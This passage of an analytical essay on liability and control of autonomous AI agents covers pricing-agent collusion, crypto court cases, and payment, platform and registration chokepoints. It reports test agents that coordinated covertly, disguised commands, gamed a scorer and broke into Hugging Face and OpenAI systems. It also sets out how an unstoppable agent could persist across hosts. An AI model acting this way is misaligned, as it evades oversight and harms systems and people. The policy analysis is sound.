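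The problem reverses with large groups. Suppose 1,000 savers' assistants withdraw deposits from a bank, and 600 withdrawals are enough to make it fail. The bank would have failed even if any one saver had kept their money there, so by this test nobody caused the failure.

Game theory has a standard way to divide such a loss, called the Shapley value. For party $i$ in a group of $n$, it is the average amount of harm that $i$ adds when the parties join in a random order:

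$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\big],$$

where $v$ is the harm that a given set of parties would do. Each petrol station joins last in half of the orders, and only the last to join causes the overcharge, so each owes €50,000. In the bank run, each assistant is the 600th to leave in one order out of every 1,000. If the failure cost €50 million, every saver would owe €50,000.

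This adds up correctly, but sharing out a loss is different from deciding who deserves to pay it. The savers did nothing wrong by moving their own money after reading bad news. A court would still need a rule about which conduct was wrongful, and it would have to work out what each smaller group would have done, which is mostly guesswork in a real market.

Proposals differ mainly in whom they would hold liable. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* argues that liability law should hold developers responsible for the technology they profit from. Firms that spoke to the DRCF preferred tiers of liability, with a clear "issuer of record" for each agent. The lawyers Prompers, Ford and Plötz expect regulators to ask whether a business could reasonably have predicted or prevented the result. That standard seems to me the fairest for petrol stations, and it will get stricter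 over time, because an owner can no longer call it unforeseeable that pricing agents keep prices high once enough published experiments have shown it.

### When there is no ordinary operator

Courts have dealt with financial software that had no ordinary operator. The cases below involve people and code, not AI agents, but they show how judges respond when a defendant claims that nobody is in charge.

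In 2021 the founders of bZeroX, a company behind a crypto trading platform, handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), in which token holders vote on changes to the software. One founder had told supporters that this would make the project "future-proof" in a changing regulatory environment. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the organisation, by then called Ooki DAO, in September 2022. The commission delivered the court papers through the website's help chat and a discussion forum.

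The judge accepted this method and ruled that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. No member formally appeared to defend it, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, with a penalty of $643,542, trading bans and an order to take the website down.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* suggests that a group can be sued even if it has no leader. But Ooki's token holders voted on a shared project, and rival petrol stations have no such project. The case is also a weak precedent because nobody contested the final judgment. Summer Mersinger, one of the regulator's commissioners, had objected to holding people liable because they voted.

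In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, citing its use by North Korean hackers. The service mixes users' cryptocurrency so that others can't trace it. Six users sued, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) an appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the government block foreigners' property. Tornado Cash's core smart contracts could not be changed, and nobody could stop anyone from using them, so the court held that they were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

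A law written about owners may therefore not apply to something nobody owns. But the ruling interprets one statute, which Congress could amend, and covers only contracts that nobody can change. An agent with no operator would also need money to buy computing power, and a court might well treat the money in its wallet as property even if its code is not.

The people who build such systems can still face trial. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Prosecutors had stressed that the founders still controlled and earned money from parts of the operation, such as the website most customers used.

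Weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would not approve new charges of unlicensed money transmission over truly decentralised software whose developers have no control over users' money. Someone who launches an agent and keeps collecting its profits would be in a weaker legal position than someone who only published the code.

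The central question in the Mango Markets case was whether a person can defraud a program. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on this crypto exchange and used them to take opposite sides of bets on its token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, which raised its price more than tenfold. Using the paper profit as collateral, he "borrowed" about $110 million of other customers' deposits.

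A jury convicted Eisenberg in April 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge threw out the first two convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. The judge acquitted him of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that he had made a false statement. The platform ran automatically and had no rule against what he did.

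The ruling on the district did not decide whether the trades were manipulation, so the case doesn't make such schemes legal. The wire fraud ruling matters more for agents that trade with other software. If a program lends to anyone whose account shows enough collateral, it may be hard to identify a lie by the borrower. This would be less of an obstacle in Britain, where the Fraud Act 2006 covers false representations made to a machine. The problem doesn't arise in romance scams, because the agents lie directly to people.

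### Political campaigns and free speech

In politics, even an explicit agreement to coordinate is usually legal. A hundred people who agree to post the same slogan on the same morning are exercising their freedom of speech and association. If one person runs a hundred invented personas, the problem is that readers don't know who is speaking.

Some laws therefore require disclosure. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people in the state about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. The EU requires labels on political advertising, and its AI Act requires developers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. These rules let enforcers act against a swarm without judging the opinions it posts. But an operator who is already hiding won't comply voluntarily, and a persona's unpaid posts may not count as advertising.

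American courts also limit how far rules on political speech can go. The Supreme Court protected anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements don't lose protection just because they are false. A ban on coordinated or misleading political posts could therefore fail in court, and it could also catch genuine campaigners who have good reasons to hide their names.

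Foreign operators have fewer rights to rely on, since federal law bars foreigners from spending money on American elections, but prosecutors usually can't reach them. In 2018 American prosecutors charged 13 Russians and three companies over the social media campaign around the 2016 election. None of the 13 came to trial, and in 2020 prosecutors dropped the case against the company that had sent lawyers to contest the charges.

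### Too little law or too much

British regulators mostly think they have enough law for now. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October 2026 that his priority was to use the regulator's existing powers to the full, according to Legal 500. He added that the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, because AI tools that give general information but no personal recommendation fall outside it, and that this was a question for society and Parliament. On 30 October the DRCF's members repeated that existing law covers personal agents, but said they were working with the government to identify gaps.

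The FCA's *The Mills Review*, from July 2026, predicts that risk will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as firms and consumers delegate more to AI, and says full autonomy is unlikely to be compatible with the current rules. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the review suggests that the FCA should, in the longer term, ask the government to strengthen some of the FCA's powers, including those over critical suppliers. Parliament's Treasury Committee wants the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 who within a firm should answer for harm caused through AI, according to MoneyAge's *Treasury Committee warns current approach to AI risks ‘serious harm’*.

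Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that the DRCF regulators' paper calls existing frameworks adequate while describing harms unlike anything those frameworks were designed for. The regulators propose little more than research and dialogue as next steps, though they did say that their paper was not policy.

I think the criticism is stronger for some harms than for others. In principle, the CMA can already act against tacit collusion through market investigations. According to the National Law Review, the CMA's separate paper on agentic AI also raises the risk that agents will collude or exchange information even where the people behind them made no explicit agreement. But regulators have no comparable power to address a bubble or a swarm of political personas without first finding someone who did wrong.

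American states have started to legislate on pricing software. California and New York both passed laws in October 2025:

- California forbids people to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to start a lawsuit, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.
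- New York treats landlords as having made an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that pools data from several owners. The law replaces the search for an agreement with a definition.

Both laws target shared software, so they probably wouldn't cover two petrol stations with separate agents. RealPage, however, argues that New York's law reaches too far. It sued in November 2025, claiming that the law violates free speech by restricting even advice based on public data.

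Others worry that general cartel law could already reach too far. A Mint columnist who wrote nine years ago that the law would be ill-suited to algorithms that learn to collude by themselves now thinks that legal doctrine can cover them and may go too far. MLex reported that a speaker at a Washington forum in March 2026 argued that even an algorithm serving a single company raises antitrust risk if it ends up stabilising prices. Taken literally, that argument would extend the risk to ordinary price matching, such as a corner shop charging the same for milk as a supermarket.

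The legal scholar Donald Turner made the classic version of this objection in 1962. He argued that a court that punishes sellers for tacit collusion has to tell them what to do instead, and it can hardly order them to ignore their competitors' prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that sellers choose to keep prices high and can choose to stop, so punishment would deter them.

Software weakens Turner's objection, because a court can order a company to remove a rival's price from a program's inputs. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington argued that the law should ban certain pricing algorithms outright. He reasoned that judges look for communication between people because they can't see people's strategies, but they can test how a program responds to a price cut. However, a test for retaliation would miss cases in which prices stay high without any threats, and an order to ignore rivals'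 prices might stop a shop from matching a rival's discount.

Lawmakers could also judge results instead of conduct and penalise sellers whenever prices stay well above the competitive level. This would deal with tacit collusion, but it would also penalise sellers for scarcity. In one of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's electricity markets, for example, a full transmission line probably kept prices high. An American appeals court rejected a related approach in 1984, when it ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could not condemn the pricing practices of four makers of petrol additives without evidence of collusion, or at least of an oppressive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

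A duty of care seems a better fit for sellers that can be found. The CMA already advises companies to test how the wording of their instructions affects a pricing agent, and to include explicit constraints against collusion. Both precautions are cheap, and the pricing simulations suggest they might work. A court could hold a station owner liable for skipping them without deciding whether the agents had "agreed". But if prices stayed high anyway, drivers would keep paying them, and an owner who had taken both precautions would owe nothing.

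Strict liability would close that gap by making owners pay for the harm whether or not they were careful. The size of the payment matters as much as the principle. If an owner gains €50,000 from high prices and has a one in four chance of having to pay it back, collusion still earns €37,500 on average. To remove the gain, the payment has to be at least

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{chance of having to pay}} = \frac{50{,}000}{0.25} = 200{,}000 \text{ euros}.$$

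American law triples damages in cartel cases, which would be enough to deter collusion only if at least one case in three succeeded. Multiplied damages are also dangerous where courts easily mistake scarcity or ordinary price-matching for collusion, because honest sellers might avoid pricing software altogether, even when it would have lowered prices.

The case for strict liability is stronger against someone who launches an agent that nobody can stop. The common law has long made people who keep tigers pay for the damage their animals do, even if they caged them carefully. Someone who deliberately gives up the power to stop an agent has even less excuse for what it does later. But victims can collect only if they can identify the person who launched it and that person has enough money to pay.

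## How agents can be stopped with and without an operator

A court can make someone pay for what agents have done, but a case takes years, and the agents may keep running until it ends. To stop them sooner, somebody has to notice them and cut off something they need, such as computing power, an account or money. In 2026 people tried this on two large groups of real agents. One group belonged to a single company, and the other had thousands of owners but used a single website. Agents that nobody can switch off are still mostly a proposal.

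### One operator: the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by telling tens of thousands of agents to each break into a piece of practice software and bring back a hidden code. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its team spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

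Nobody had ordered the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because no one could break into the practice software in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The stuck agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because most already had the right code and the extra check they were trying to get past didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test.

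The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report.

| 2026 | The agents | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Leave notes for one another on an internal software service, and reach the internet | One team notices late in the month |
| 27 June | Probe the internal network | Staff trace an alert to the hacking test but let it run |
| 4–7 July | Overload the service until it fails | Repairs the service, which clears the board, and resumes testing |
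| 8 July | Build a new board | – |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | Take over part of OpenAI's own research systems | Starts an investigation after a security alert |
| 20 July | – | Links the agents to the break-in and starts to contain them |
| 23–29 July | – | Shuts down the family of models most responsible |

OpenAI could have stopped these agents at any time. It learned that they were responsible nine days after the break-in began, and it started to contain them that day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The leaders who dealt with the service failure in early July wiped the message board without knowing what it was, and the agents had a new one within days.

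The attack on Hugging Face was already over by 20 July. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but doesn't know why so many ended at once. If the runs had reached a preset limit, that limit did more to end the attack than any action by OpenAI staff.

The group started without a leader, but one agent soon came to act somewhat like one. It sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Removing this agent might have slowed the group. But it had taken over from the agent that started the board, so the others might have replaced it too.

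Hugging Face could repair its own systems but could not reach the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said the company didn't know whether they ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection only because OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and got in touch, which a criminal operator would not have done.

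The incident caused no financial or political harm, and all the agents came from one developer, which had trained its models to work in teams on other tasks. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can start to coordinate without being ordered to, but weaker evidence that agents with different owners would do so. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it says are often unreliable. The logs had some gaps, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. An operator that relies on such logs may therefore miss things even in its own test.

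### Many owners on one platform: Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site much like Reddit but only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Owners run the agents on their own or rented computers and write the files that set each agent's personality and interests. Within days, agents on the site appeared to have founded a religion, invented a private language and declared hostility to humanity. Meta bought the site in March (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook*, 2026).

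People were behind much of the spectacle. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, examined six of these viral episodes and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Li's main clue was timing. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, while people step in whenever they like, so Li measured how irregular the gaps between an agent's posts were:

$$\text{irregularity} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps}}{\text{average gap}}.$$

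Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence. The rest scored in between and were unclear.

These percentages are rough. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time. Its score is then $\sqrt{1-p}$, so an agent that posts on half its visits scores 0.71 and lands in the unclear group, even though nobody interfered with it. To score below 0.5, it has to post on more than three quarters of its visits. Outages also distort the score, and Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study. An agent with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap scores about 1.4, so it looks human unless the researcher leaves out the long gap.

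Other evidence points to human involvement. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only about 185,000 agents that ever posted or commented, and the number active each week has fallen by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000.

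*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify 228,684 early posts and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were in a "manipulative" category that the researchers say may be too broad. Only 1.48% of all posts were openly malicious, such as attempts to steal passwords or get other agents to run dangerous commands. The researchers also found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. At that rate, a spammer could match the whole site's output for 31 January in under nine minutes. The researchers attribute such bursts to a small number of people who got past the site's checks, rather than to thousands of agents choosing to cooperate.

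The platform could do a good deal about behaviour on its own pages. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments before it intervened and 0.5% afterwards. After the site's outage, every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li never saw 75.4% of the previously autonomous agents again. Some owners would have lost interest anyway, but requiring a person to renew an agent's access periodically would remove many agents that nobody looks after. *Form Without Function* (2026) adds that hard limits changed the agents' behaviour overnight, while the agents largely ignored gentler guidance. Their uniform, flattering tone didn't change, and the study attributes this to the underlying models, which the site doesn't control.

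Moltbook also has no power over agents outside its site. It can delete a post with instructions for installing harmful software, but it can't remove the software from an owner's computer. A banned agent keeps running and can use the same passwords, wallet and email account elsewhere.

### No operator: what exists and what people only propose

An agent that uses an open-weight model still has an operator, the person who controls the computer, but that person is hard for others to find. Open-weight models are also not far behind the best models. *Agents of change*, a speech about AI and financial stability (Breeden, 2026), put the gap at perhaps four to eight months and noted that people can breach open-weight models' safeguards. By that estimate, open-weight models could match OpenAI's July agents between November 2026 and March 2027.

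Most of the parts for an agent with no operator already exist, including smart contracts, sealed processors and, as in the Spore.fun experiment, agents with their own wallets. An agent that combines all these parts, earns enough to cover its expenses and moves between hosts for years without human help still exists only as a design.

The main obstacle to building an agent that nobody can shut down is that a language model is far too large to run inside a smart contract. The contract can hold the money and the rules, but the model has to run on somebody's hardware, and the owner can shut it off even if the processor is sealed. To keep running after one host shuts it off, the agent would need copies with several hosts and would have to pay all of them.

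An agent with savings might be able to keep running for years without income. If one copy costs \$2 an hour to run, or \$17,520 a year, an agent with \$500,000 could run five copies for nearly six years. Cutting off its income would therefore stop it slowly, while freezing its savings or persuading its hosts to stop hosting it would work at once.

Outsiders should also doubt claims that an agent has no operator. The person who launched it may have kept a copy of its keys, and would have good reason to deny this if the agent broke the law.

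### What each chokepoint can see and refuse

If no operator can or will stop an agent, the next option is to refuse it a service it depends on. The most commonly suggested controls vary widely in strength.

| Chokepoint | What it sees | What it can refuse | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and card networks | Who pays whom, and how much | Payments and accounts | Crypto, or a person who lends an account |
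| Exchanges | Orders and prices | All trading for a while | Trading earlier, or on a market without halts |
| Agent registers | Declared agents and who answers for them | Undeclared agents, if other services check | Posing as a person |
| Social platforms | Accounts, posts and timing | Posts, accounts and access | Moving to another site |
| Online marketplaces | Prices and sales | Prominence in search results | Selling elsewhere |

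### Payment access

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton (2025) argues that payments are the main chokepoint. A few large institutions handle most of the world's payments, and they already have to watch for money laundering. They could require owners to register any wallet that an agent controls, cap its spending, and cut it off in an emergency. Denton argues that an AI system without financial access cannot act on a meaningful scale, at least in today's economy.

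Payment controls are less useful against agents that need little money. OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face describes no purchases. The agents used their operator's computers, free public services and passwords that people had carelessly left online. A swarm of political personas might also need little money once it is running. Payment controls work much better against fraud, because the fraudster has to collect the money somehow. They are of little use against petrol stations whose agents keep prices high, since each payment looks like an ordinary sale.

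Spending caps work only if they apply to each owner rather than to each wallet. If an owner had 88 agents, the average on Moltbook, and each agent had its own wallet, a cap of €100 a day per wallet would let that owner spend €8,800 a day.

Denton has two replies to the objection that agents could use crypto. First, most work and goods are still sold only for ordinary money, so an agent has to convert its crypto at an exchange, and regulators can watch the exchanges. Second, he expects central points to emerge within crypto itself, such as the companies that issue stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency like the dollar). The largest issuers can freeze tokens in a particular wallet. But no company can freeze bitcoin in this way, and an agent that earns crypto and pays its hosts in crypto never has to convert it.

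Payment firms can misuse this power or come under pressure to do so. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret American documents, although no court had convicted it of anything. The next year WikiLeaks began to accept bitcoin. Denton proposes keeping ordinary people out of the system by giving agents a separate tier with tighter rules. A bank would then have to distinguish an agent's payments from its owner's, which would mean monitoring both more closely. People the bank mistook for agents would lose access to their own money.

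### Trading halts and kill switches

Breeden raised the idea of guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank of England is exploring this but has not adopted it. It is simulating markets of agents with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to learn which design features cause herding.

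American exchanges already stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their orders at once. A firm's control stops only its own agents, but a market-wide halt doesn't require an operator's consent or proof of collusion, so it is one of the few controls that would also work on agents that act alike without colluding.

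However, a halt only responds to sudden price moves, so traders that quietly hold back never trigger one. A halt could also come too late to catch speculators who plan a bubble. In the simplified bubble described earlier, the speculators' sales push the price from 110 to 106, a fall of under 4%, and their victims' sales then take it down to 100. A 7% halt would start at about 102, after the speculators had left and while their victims were still trying to sell.

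Trading halts can cause the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had twice closed the market early and investors had hurried to sell before the next halt. Agents that know the threshold could rush to sell within seconds. Many crypto markets have no one who could halt trading.

### Registration and identity

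*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes ways to link an agent to a person or company accountable for it, and shared systems for reporting incidents and undoing an agent's actions. Most later standards come from online shopping. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, approved agents sign their requests so that shops can distinguish them from unknown bots. Google's Agent Payments Protocol attaches the user's signed permission to a purchase.

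Moltbook has tried a basic form of registration on a large scale. To claim an agent, its owner confirms an email address and posts a code on X. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that the site listed 2.92 million agents on 1 October, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified link to a person. The link shows who owns an agent, but not who decides what it writes or whether the same person owns many others.

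A register would help most with the petrol stations, because their owners have no reason to hide and a regulator could learn from it that two rivals use the same model. It would help least with a gang whose fake personas pose as people, since the gang will not declare them. A site would have to ask everyone to prove they are human to catch those personas. A dissident or abuse victim who writes under a false name would then have to trust the site, and anyone who can pressure it, with their identity.

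Whoever keeps the register also gains power over everyone in it. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) reports that Meta singled out the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents when it bought Moltbook. If most agents come to find one another through one company's directory, that company can hide a competitor's agents. A government could also order the company to hide agents belonging to the government's opponents.

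### Platforms, advertisers and app stores

In their article on the danger of AI swarms, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues call for platforms to monitor continuously for coordinated accounts. Platforms are best placed to do this because they can compare login and timing data that outsiders never see. But fake accounts add to the traffic figures that a platform shows investors, so it may not want to look hard for them.

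Advertisers and app stores can put pressure on such a platform. An advertiser who learns that a tenth of a site's audience is fake has reason to pay a tenth less. An app store can threaten to remove a site's app, which would reduce the site's human readership. Neither can directly control the agents, which usually post through a software interface and don't need an app. Advertisers and app stores also can't pressure a site that has no advertising and no app, such as the German wiki that thousands of agents used as a message board.

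In September 2021, Apple and Google removed an app made by Alexei Navalny's movement from their app stores after the Russian government threatened their staff. The app told Russians which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A rule against coordinated political activity would have given the government a legitimate-sounding reason to demand the removal, because the app's purpose was to coordinate votes.

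AI companies that monitor their own models also block legitimate users. After the break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions with leading hosted models. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Restrictions on open-weight models would have removed that option too.

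### Market rules that make collusion unprofitable

Market rules can discourage collusion even if nobody identifies the colluders. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) simulated an online marketplace whose sellers set prices with Q-learning algorithms. When the marketplace gave more prominence to sellers that cut their prices, the algorithms were less able to keep prices high. The most effective rules took account of past prices and let a seller that had cut its price keep its advantage for some time.

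The condition for two stations to keep colluding explains why time matters. In the earlier example, $C=15$, $D=22$ and $N=10$ were the profits per round from colluding, undercutting and competing. If a marketplace protects the undercutter's advantage for $k$ rounds instead of one, collusion lasts only if

$$\delta^k \ge \frac{D-C}{D-N} = \frac{22-15}{22-10} \approx 0.58.$$

Suppose prices change daily and a seller values a euro a year from now at 50 cents. Then $\delta^k = 0.5^{k/365}$, and the marketplace has to protect the undercutter for about 284 days. If it also sends the undercutter enough customers to raise $D$ to 30, about 152 days suffice. These periods are long, but the calculation assumes that rivals punish a price cut forever. The language models that Fish and colleagues tested hardly punished price cuts, so a smaller reward might be enough to make them compete.

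A second approach is to fine agents automatically. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this on language models that chose how much to sell in a simulated market. In one version, the agents had only written instructions not to collude. In another, a separate program monitored the agents for signs of coordination and imposed penalties according to published rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without controls and 5.6% of the runs with penalties, with 90 runs of each kind. The written ban made no reliable difference, but one did work in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, so the effect of a ban seems to depend on the model, the wording or the market.

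These rules work only where someone runs the market. Amazon can decide which sellers its customers see first, but no one has the same power over the petrol stations in a town. A marketplace that sells its own goods could also use the ranking to favour itself. Automatic fines would sometimes hit sellers that raised their prices together because their costs had gone up.

### Whether a decentralised group always has a hub

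Most of these controls depend on Denton's claim that networks form central points whatever their purpose. Moltbook supports this claim, since Exame found 80% of recent sampled posts in just one of the site's more than 33,000 communities. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% while the site was going viral. OpenAI's agents also gathered on one main message board and took many of their tasks from one coordinator, although nobody had designed either.

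But shutting down a busy hub stops the other agents only if they can't do without it. The four Moltbook accounts that wrote 32% of the comments were easy to stop, but the agents behind the other 68% carried on. OpenAI's agents soon replaced the first board they lost, and METR mentions that the agents also used smaller boards at the same time.

An agent often needs only one willing supplier to keep running. If 20 firms could host an operator-free agent and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Even if each has a 99% chance of refusing, the agent finds a host about one time in five.

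After the United States sanctioned the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash in 2022, most new blocks on the Ethereum blockchain came for a while through intermediaries that left out sanctioned transactions. Users hardly noticed, because other blocks still included their transactions after a short delay. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 80% of blocks leave a transaction out, it goes through after five blocks on average, which takes a minute instead of 12 seconds.

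Denton could fairly answer that enforcement only has to make the crime difficult enough to discourage most people. That works against a gang that wants a quick profit and will switch to an easier crime, but less well against an agent that can approach every supplier in turn and keep asking indefinitely.

Tacit collusion may have no hub. The agents of two petrol stations can collude just by reading each other's posted prices. A regulator could break that link only by hiding the prices, which would also hide them from drivers.
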